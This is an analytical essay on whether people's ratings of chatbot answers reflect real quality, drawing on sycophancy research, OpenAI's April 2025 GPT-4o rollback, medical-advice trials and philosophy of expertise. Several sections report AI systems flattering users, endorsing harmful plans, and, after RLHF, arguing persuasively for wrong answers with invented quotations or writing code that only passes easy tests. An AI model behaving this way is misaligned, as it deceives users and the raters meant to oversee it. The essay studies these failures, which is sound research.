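Adjusting scores for style can remove real differences in quality. An extra paragraph can make an answer both more useful and more superficially appealing, and votes don't separate the two effects. Unless the calculation includes another measure of usefulness, its length term captures both effects and the adjustment removes both. A model will then be underrated if its answers are longer because they explain more.

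In Scale AI's data, users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a wait with careful thought, or that the calculation has missed some other difference between fast and slow answers. The slow models included versions that reason at length before replying, and these beat their faster counterparts on difficult prompts. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh, and at least some of that drop was probably due to the adjustment removing credit for better answers.

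Raters may also prefer a certain tone or layout because it makes the answer more useful. On Arena, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, apparently because some users ask the chatbot to insult them as a joke, and a rude answer to "roast me" follows the instruction. Someone with bleach in one eye will find numbered steps easier to follow than a paragraph.

If raters prefer longer answers partly because they are more useful and partly because length itself appeals to them, a wordy model ranks higher than its content deserves in the raw ranking and lower than it deserves in the adjusted one. Its proper rank is somewhere between the two, but the votes alone aren't enough to determine where.

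Changing the length of the answers directly is more informative than adjusting for length statistically. When Howe and colleagues told GPT-4 to write no more than newspaper columnists did, raters still preferred its advice about 73% of the time. GPT-4 presumably had to leave out some useful advice to fit, which makes the result more impressive than the same figure from a statistical adjustment.

### Convincing agreement

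Raters can also prefer an answer because it agrees with the person who asked. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence that human preferences contribute to sycophancy.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from human preference data that Anthropic had used to train reward models. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a model much like Bradley–Terry estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed the chance that an answer was preferred by more than about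 six percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

The researchers then tested agreement against truth more directly, with 266 common misconceptions. Each time, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One reply agreed with the user, and the researchers chose it as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. A second reply only corrected the user, and a third also explained why the user was wrong.

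The reward model for Claude 2 (2023) scored persuasive agreement with a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreement higher in 45% of cases. The explanation made the correction longer, so an adjustment that treated all of the added length as style would have discounted the reasons that made the correction convincing.

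People also mostly preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters were paid crowdworkers without internet access. None of them was the user who held the mistaken belief, so they had no reason to feel flattered by a reply that supported it. When they chose the wrong answer, it was most likely because they found it convincing.

### The pleasure of being told you were right

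*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study of what people like to hear about themselves. The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than humans.

That figure looks like a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio. It draws on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used only posts where the vote went against the writer, so the human approval rate was zero by design and a ratio can't be calculated. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. Zero is a rather harsh baseline, because a single human reader would surely have sided with the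 writer sometimes.

In a preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared models' replies to general requests for advice with human replies from professional columnists and popular Reddit comments. Among replies that explicitly approved or disapproved, 39% of the human replies approved, compared with about 87% of the models'. The median model took a side in only 885 of 3,027 cases, so these rates don't show that chatbots endorse nearly everything. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful plans, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

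Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then compared replies that approved of the participant's behavior with replies that disapproved. In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict that Reddit readers had judged to be their fault. The researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, or whether it supposedly came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of approval, in points on seven-point scales:

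| Experiment | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the conflict | Quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, stated author varied | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants who received approval became surer that they were right and less willing to apologize or change their behavior. They still rated the approving replies higher for quality, by 9 to 15%. They also trusted the chatbot more. In the live chat and the experiment that varied tone, they were 13% more willing to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

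The tone experiment is relevant to the expert comparisons because it tested warmth separately from agreement. Approval raised ratings of quality, but a warm, informal style had no significant effect on them. This is hard to reconcile with Arena's finding that cheerful answers win, unless part of what Arena measured as a positive tone was agreement or good news. The stated author also affected ratings of quality, which were 0.64 points higher when participants believed a person had written the reply. Approval added 0.90 points in the same experiment. Believing that a person had written the reply did not change how much it influenced participants' view of the conflict.

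The experiments had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The gap in quality ratings could therefore reflect dislike of criticism as much as enjoyment of praise. In the live chat, nobody had established that the participants were in the wrong, so some may have behaved well and had good reason to give a disapproving chatbot a low score.

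### A sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI saw a related problem on a much larger scale in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, fully released on April 25, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

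User ratings contributed to the mistake twice. During training, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, it also tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' response.

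OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that it had focused "too much on short-term feedback". The episode is good evidence that a model can please its users in a trial and still be worse for them. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up signal, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. It did not publish a test in which only the user ratings changed.

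### How many votes agreement wins

Agreement is often the right response, so counting every instance of it exaggerates sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to avoid this by first judging whether the user's claim was sound. Their AI grader, which matched human judgments about 92% of the time, then scored how agreeable each reply was. They applied it to three collections of human preferences. The last column of this table leaves out pairs in which both answers were equally agreeable:

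| Preference data | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | Win rate of the more agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworker data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

So people favored agreement only modestly, and often when the user was right, but this varied with the raters and the subject. When a user made an unsound claim about morals or relationships, Arena's voters chose the more agreeable answer 23 points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, which gathered judgments from five countries to study differences in values, the more agreeable answer did slightly worse in such cases. The difference may be partly because Arena's voters were judging replies to their own messages, but the models and questions also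 differed.

Based on these figures, an AI answer would have won about 59% of the votes if it had always been the more agreeable one and had no other advantage. ChatGPT won 78.6% against physicians on Reddit, and Gemini won 75.9% against law professors. For a rough comparison, a 59% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.36 on the Bradley–Terry scale, ChatGPT's to 1.30 and Gemini's to 1.15. Chatbots and people probably differ more in agreeableness than two chatbots do, so the effect could be larger, but it would have to be about three times as large to explain either result by itself.

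Developers also use AI models as judges in training, and these can reward agreement as human votes can. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasized values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than a version trained with a judge whose instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. They also cite a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic.

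### Judging advice to someone else

Flattery had less opportunity to influence most of the expert comparisons. A law professor reading an answer to a student's question about contracts isn't flattered when the answer tells the student they are right. Few of the law questions contained a false premise that a chatbot could have agreed with. GPT-3.5 often advised seeing a health care provider, which is unlikely to please a patient hoping for reassurance.

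Personal advice leaves more room for flattery, because people who write to a columnist are often partly at fault. Even there, a stranger may be less forgiving than the person who wrote the letter. Readers of r/AmITheAsshole condemned the writers of those 2,000 posts, and a reply that excused the writers might well have lost their votes. GPT-4's success against columnists among third-party raters is therefore hard to attribute to flattery.

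Studies of emotional support give some evidence against flattery as the reason people prefer AI replies. If flattery were the reason, AI's lead should be larger among people who receive the replies than among strangers. But when Wenger and colleagues reused the replies from the crisis responder study, the lead was smaller among people who imagined receiving them than it had been among strangers. The two studies were not closely matched, however.

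Third-party raters can still be persuaded by a well-argued reply that is wrong, the other problem Sharma and colleagues identified. They may also reward validation without enjoying it themselves. Raters in the crisis responder study scored how validating each reply was, which favors replies that take the writer's side. A rater can honestly give such a reply a high score without having an opinion on whether the writer deserved the support.

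The chatbots in these tests were probably less agreeable than the ones people use every day. Many assistants now store information about their users, which a fresh session lacks. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. It also rose after a long personal conversation, even one with a different user, but fell slightly after a long stretch of impersonal text. Someone who has confided in the same assistant for months may therefore get a more indulgent answer than any the raters saw.

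## Whether preferred answers are accurate and help people

Raters can approve of an inaccurate answer, and neither approval nor accuracy guarantees that an answer will help the person who relies on it. For example, someone with chest pain and a panel of raters may both appreciate a warm reply that blames stress, even though the pain could be from a heart attack.

Raters' approval is a good guide to accuracy only if they reliably notice errors. The pharmacologist in Hannover caught many errors, but most people who consult a chatbot lack that training. Even an accurate answer helps only if people understand it and act on it, so researchers have also measured whether chatbots improve people's decisions and, much less often, their health.

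### Lay readers and inaccurate medical answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in NEJM AI in 2025) tested whether members of the public can tell good medical answers from bad ones. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where registered physicians answer patients, and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, also answer them. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate. From their verdicts, the researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low.

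Three experiments followed, with 100 people in each. Every participant read ten questions with one answer apiece, drawn from 30 doctors' answers, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 inaccurate ones. In the first experiment, participants guessed who had written each answer and were right about half the time. In the second, 96 participants rated the answers without knowing the source, imagining that they were the patient. All scores except the first row are on a scale of 1 to 5:

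| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants accepted 87% of the inaccurate AI answers as valid, compared with 95% of the accurate ones, so they noticed some difference. They also said they were about as willing to follow inaccurate AI advice as accurate AI advice or a doctor's, with no statistically significant differences.

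Clarity might explain these ratings, but length does not, because all three sets of answers averaged between 40 and 47 words. The doctors' replies printed in the paper are hurried and full of typing errors, and one mostly repeats the patient's question before recommending a visit to a doctor. But a clumsy reply can still be better. When a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin, the doctor said no, explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and described how a drain lets it out. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help, "but this is not guaranteed".

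The study is less alarming than its title, because "low accuracy" includes more than dangerous advice. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, giving 3 points for yes, 2 for maybe and 1 for no, and an answer needed at least 10 of the 12 possible points to count as accurate. An answer with one yes and three maybes scored 9, so it could be classed as low accuracy even though no physician had called it wrong. These physicians also knew they were judging an AI. When others rated the doctors' and the AI's answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "low accuracy" answers that participants trusted may therefore have been acceptable.

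Shekar and colleagues also count it as a harm that people would seek medical attention after reading an inaccurate answer, since the visit might be unnecessary. But the visit might equally stop them from acting on the answer.

What people say they would do only roughly predicts what they do. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people online, 63 of whom had consulted chatbots about health. Thirty of the 63 had followed the advice they got, a lower rate than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. But only 12 of them had checked the information elsewhere, which was also a lower rate than for the other sources.

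### Training a model to win approval

If people often can't tell right answers from wrong ones, training a chatbot on their approval could make it more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which compared small models from 2023 before and after RLHF on two tasks with known correct answers.

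In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. A person who could consult the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 participants were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and one of ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run the program on their own test cases.

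For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a couple of simple tests.

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three setups, but approval rose in all of them. The last two columns show how often people accepted an answer as correct on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

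| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters' overall error rates make it possible to work out where the extra approval came from. If accuracy stays the same, approval can rise because people accept more correct answers, which lowers their error rate, or because they accept more wrong ones, which raises it. As shares of all answers:

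newly accepted wrong answers = (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2

newly accepted correct answers = (change in approval − change in error rate) / 2

With the Chatbot Arena reward, the error rate rose by 7.4 points, from 40.8% to 48.2%. So about 8.4 of the 9.4 points of extra approval came from wrong answers and 1.0 from correct ones. In programming, the error rate rose by 14.4 points, and wrong programs account for essentially all of the extra approval. With the task-specific reward, the error rate rose by 15.6 points to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. People accepted more wrong answers (10.8 points) and fewer correct ones (4.8 points).

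People spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, and the students wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness was not the reason for their mistakes. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented better evidence. One of them supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few tests a student was likely to try.

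*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became a standard citation for the danger of training on approval. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training code cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answers to 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could not recognize a correct answer. Under these conditions, the model could learn little except how to sound right.

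Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though it no longer lost accuracy as its reward went up. They did not rerun the programming task, where the code had also cut off about a third of the problems, or repeat the tests with people.

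Wen's team defended the setup in a reply that appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique. They pointed out that common training software cuts off long text, and that people who check answers rarely have time to read a long source. This describes hurried raters fairly, but even they can look something up in the passage, unlike a reward model that never receives it. The original paper presented the setup as ordinary RLHF and did not mention the cuts.

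The experiment's faults were in the training, not in the tests with people, so it is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading but better evidence about raters. Raters who had the passage and were paid a bonus for being right still accepted far more wrong answers once a model had learned to argue well. But when Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found that rewarding approval can improve accuracy when the judge has the facts. A lay reader judging medical advice is in much the same position as the reward model that was not given the story.

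*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports another experiment, in which RLHF increased both approval and misleading language. The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score rose to more than 80%. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words increased by about 10% and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, by about 4%. An answer can use weasel words and paltering without containing an error, so fact-checking would miss the problem.

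### What models knew and what users learned

A rater judges a finished answer, but a person with a symptom has to describe it, understand the reply and decide what to do, and information can be lost at each step. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much is lost. A first version appeared in April 2025, and the models date from 2024.

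Doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones, pneumonia or a bleed around the brain. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios as if they were the patient. They had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

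The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using any of the three models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The models themselves could nearly always name a relevant condition. The control group, which used a search engine, chose the right level of care about as often and was significantly better at naming conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times as high, which corresponds to a success rate of up to about 48%.

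On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time on their own but only 69% of the time when talking to a user, a drop of about 26 points caused by how the conversations went. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those users supplied more later.

At least another 34 points were lost between the models' suggestions and the users' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of them correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, 38.7% of them correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right 34% of the time, so users' own judgment added less than five points.

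The models also made mistakes. Two users described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. A rater who didn't recognize the condition might have liked either reply.

A blinded comparison would miss most of the trouble people had identifying conditions with a model's help, and so did two tests without real users. The models often scored above 80% on licensing exam questions about conditions that fewer than 20% of their users identified. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated results also did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

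*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's own account and a tidy case description. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. A chatbot that simply answers the patient's first message skips that step, however good its answer is. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

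The trial's limits could have skewed its results in either direction. Participants read about symptoms they did not have. A person in pain knows their own symptoms better, but may also panic. The conditions were common, which favors a search engine, and a chatbot might help more with a rare disease.

Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with lay users and 2026 models. Testing newer models without users doesn't replace such a trial, and it can also make the models look worse than they are. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested several recent models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, on judging how urgently patients needed care. The models did better with messages written as a patient might write them than with exam-style questions that made them choose a letter. But real patients leave out information in ways that researchers don't anticipate.

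### A newer chatbot and real appointments

The closest thing to an update is Google's *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which recruited people in the United States who wanted to prepare for their own doctor's appointments. Some used a Gemini 2.5 Flash chatbot with detailed instructions to ask about their symptoms and history, explain what to expect and help them write questions for the doctor. The control group used a chatbot running on the same model with minimal instructions.

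The structured chatbot did better with patients and clinicians alike:

| | Structured chatbot | Plain chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Patient felt prepared | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Patient felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Patient was satisfied | 74.0% | 62.0% |
| Clinician rated the preparation comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Clinician rated it suited to the patient's situation | 98.9% | 90.4% |

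In the trial by Bean and colleagues, users left out information the model needed, a problem that a chatbot can address by asking questions. But the study of this kind of chatbot also gave its control group a chatbot, so it can't show that either one is better than spending ten minutes writing with pen and paper.

Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversation. Patients and clinicians favored the same chatbot on average, but a patient's satisfaction with a particular conversation did not reliably indicate that a clinician would rate it highly. The researchers tested whether the correlation was stronger than 0.30, so they could have missed a weaker one. Clinicians also gave nearly every conversation good marks for safety, which left little variation for patients' ratings to correlate with.

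### Users with medical training

Some people in Bean's trial failed because they couldn't judge the suggestions they received, so users who know more medicine should get more out of a model, but the evidence is mixed. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with access to a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% in the control group. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model and none of the others got the diagnosis right.

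*Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a pilot trial in which teams of students handled simulated emergencies, found that teams with a language model were neither faster nor more accurate than teams without one. In three of the 18 scenarios, every team that had the model chose the wrong answer. Teams with the model kept pausing to read its output, talked to one another less and often left the decision to it. Diagnosing a rare disease depends largely on recall, which language models are good at, but a team treating an injured patient has little time to consult a model or question its suggestions.

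Experienced doctors can also accept a model's mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions each answered 16 questions with a model's help. The invitation did not mention that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The paper reports that the physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they should not have.

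A model can improve a physician's average accuracy and still cause new harm to particular patients. The model was right on about 86% of the questions in the pool the researchers drew from. If a physician who is right 70% of the time alone started adopting every answer the model gives, their accuracy would rise by about 16 points. But they would also get wrong every question the model gets wrong, including some they would have answered correctly without it. A physician who likes the model more will probably check it less.

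### Whether patients get better

The strongest evidence that a chatbot can improve people's health comes from a trial of Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built to treat mental illness. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot reduced the symptoms of all three conditions more than waiting did.

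The Therabot result differs from a high rating for compassion because the researchers measured symptoms. People tend to sign up for treatment when they feel particularly bad, and many would have improved without it. But that applies equally to the control group on the waiting list, so it can't explain why the Therabot group improved more.

But the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list. People on the list received no daily prompts, were given no person or chatbot to confide in, and knew that their treatment had not started. Any of these could account for part of the difference, and a workbook or a weekly phone call might have produced some of the same benefit. To find out whether Therabot is as good as therapy, researchers would have to assign some participants to a therapist.

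That limit is easy to miss in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), which reports that people could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional. This describes how participants felt about the chatbot, and the trial had no group with a professional to compare them with. (The article also gives the number of participants as 106, which seems to count only those who received Therabot.)

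The result also does not carry over to the general chatbots whose sympathetic replies raters preferred to those of crisis responders. Heinz and colleagues wrote in their paper, as quoted in Psychiatric News, that existing companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". They designed Therabot around established treatment techniques.

Penda Health, which runs primary care centers across Nairobi, gives the AI's advice to the clinician instead of the patient. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes the development of its tool, AI Consult. Penda first used a system of fixed rules. Combined with other quality improvements, this system had a large effect, but it could not handle the variety of cases that clinicians saw each day. Penda introduced a version based on a language model in February 2024, audited 100 randomly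 selected cases for safety, and released a second version in January 2025. The designers wanted the tool to advise clinicians at important decisions without tiring them with too many alerts.

Penda's care was already improving for other reasons, so comparing visits before and after the AI tool arrived would credit it with some of that improvement. The fair comparison is with clinicians who see similar patients over the same period without the tool. If the tool prevents clinicians' errors, it improves their decisions, but any effect on health takes a great many visits to detect because patients with a cold or a sprain usually recover whether or not the clinician made a mistake.

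To test the blinded comparisons directly, researchers could randomly send patients either a physician's written answer or a chatbot's, and find out later how the patients were. For minor complaints, this would be safe enough if another physician read every answer first. Keeping in touch with the patients might be the hardest part. After 14 days, Tan and colleagues invited their participants to a second survey, about their appointments rather than their health, and received replies for only 95 of the 866 conversations.

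## What a preference can prove where there is no answer key

A pharmacologist can look up whether Actrapid is a painkiller, and a researcher can ask patients two weeks later whether they feel better, but neither method works for advice about disinheriting a child or a reply to someone in mourning. Nearly all the evidence about how good AI is at ethics and emotional support therefore consists of ratings. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, nevertheless told Scientific American that the moral reasoning of large language models is "way better" than an average person's. Ratings can support such a claim only if raters tend to prefer better reasoning.

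### Two roles of a rating

A rating can be evidence of a quality, such as sound moral reasoning, that an answer has whether or not anyone notices it. GPT-4 suggested to the man with the secret trust fund that his spouse might have worked less hard if they had known about the money, overlooking his explanation in the letter that his spouse worked out of love for the job. The argument would still have this flaw if every rater had missed it and voted for GPT-4.

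A rater's reaction can also be part of the quality being rated. Suppose a woman writes about her father's death and the reply makes her feel understood, which was most of its purpose. When she says she feels understood, she is reporting that success directly, whereas a vote for GPT-4's argument is only a fallible sign of success.

Only the recipient's reaction has this second role. A stranger who rates the same reply is in effect predicting how the recipient would feel, and the prediction can be wrong. The raters who found GPT-4 more compassionate than crisis responders were strangers, so their scores were only evidence of how a recipient would feel. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024), which is broadly optimistic about the technology, makes the same point about the Reddit study and calls the recipient's view the "more central question".

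Depending on what the recipient wanted, her own rating can also be only evidence that she got it. Mark Davis, a psychologist at Eckerd College, complained to the Association for Psychological Science that people use "empathy" to mean several things, including compassion and signs that someone has understood you. If she wanted someone to actually understand her, feeling understood is evidence that someone did, but it may mislead her.

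Many real requests combine a need the asker can judge with one he can't judge well. For example, a man who shouted at his brother during their father's funeral might write about it that night, miserable. He wants comfort, and he is the authority on whether he got it. He also needs to know whether he should apologize, but his satisfaction with a reply proves very little about whether its advice is right. He might give 5 out of 5 to a reply that says his brother provoked him, even if following it leaves the brothers not speaking. The two needs also interact, since he may accept hard advice more readily from someone who seems to understand him. A single score for the "better" reply combines the comfort, the advice and their effect on each other, and nobody can separate them afterward.

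### How a novice can recognize an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman described the raters' difficulty in *Experts* (2001), which asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He defined an expert as someone who holds many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and can work out true answers to new questions. A person can have the reputation of an expert without being one, and a novice can't discover this by checking the person's claims, because most of the claims that matter are "esoteric", meaning that a novice can't establish whether they are true.

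Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that might help a novice choose between experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. Blinded raters have only the arguments, and few of them. Goldman thought a novice could learn from a debate without following its details. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. But he warned that speed and smoothness are poor signs of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed through "stylistic polish". The two advisers in a blinded comparison never answer each other, so raters see the polish but not the rebuttals, which are the more useful sign.

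Goldman also credits Scott Brewer with observing that a speaker's demeanor is an especially bad guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as there was in the days of the sophists and still is in courtrooms. RLHF has created a similar incentive for written answers by training models to produce the ones raters prefer.

Goldman suggested that track records may be a novice's best evidence. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see who was right. Ethical advice includes some predictions that can be checked this way, such as that a husband will forgive a confession, but no later event will let everyone see whether confessing was the right thing to do.

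### Why more raters may not help

A large number of raters can make up for the weakness of each one under the conditions of the Condorcet jury theorem, which Schuster and Kilov (2025) describe in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*. In the theorem's usual form, if each voter is right more than half the time and voters make their mistakes independently, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

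Goldman's analysis shows why independence matters. Suppose that X believes a claim H. The strength of this as evidence for H is

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

When Y agrees with X, the novice multiplies that ratio by another:

P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)

If Y would follow X just as readily when X is wrong, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers, whose number doesn't matter. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. But even raters who don't copy one another can make the same errors if the same thing misleads them all.

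In an invented example, the two pieces of advice in each pair differ by 0.325 in soundness and 0.525 in polish on the Bradley–Terry scale. The sounder advice is the more polished in half of the pairs and the less polished in the other half.

| The sounder advice is... | Raters who choose it | A majority of 1,000 raters chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| More polished | 70% | Almost always |
| Less polished | 45% | Almost never |
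| Average | 57.5% | About 50% |

A single rater is right 57.5% of the time, while the majority of a thousand raters is right only about half the time. Adding raters removes their random errors but not the error they share. The majorities would differ in size, 70% against 55%, but a researcher could learn from that difference only if they already knew how strongly polish and soundness affect votes.

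The advice and the raters' opinions may also come from the same source. Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, argues in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) that AI's high ratings for empathy come from a "wisdom of the crowd" effect. A model trained on the writing of millions of people averages out their individual lapses, much as the average of many guesses at a fair came close to the weight of a cow. This could make a reply better as well as more popular. But if a model's ethical advice reflects the "cultural average" that Appiah suspected, raters' approval mainly confirms that the opinion is common, and most people have at times shared the same moral errors.

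Raters of ethical advice differ in one respect from Goldman's novice, who has no opinion on the subject or does not trust it. Most adults have firm opinions about deceiving a spouse, and tend to judge an adviser by whether they agree with the advice. Scientists assess each other similarly, using what they already believe about the subject. This is reasonable for raters if their moral opinions are about as good as a specialist's, which depends on whether there are moral specialists.

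### Whether anyone is a moral expert

For much of the twentieth century, leading philosophers said there were no moral experts. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgments express attitudes and cannot be true or false, and C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong. Peter Singer's *Moral Experts* (1972) argued against both. Someone deciding whether to eat meat needs facts about animal suffering, farming and nutrition. They must work out which facts are relevant, combine them with their moral views, and avoid being biased by their taste for meat. A person who knows the concepts and arguments and has plenty of time should therefore reach a "soundly based conclusion" more often than a person who lacks both that knowledge and the time.

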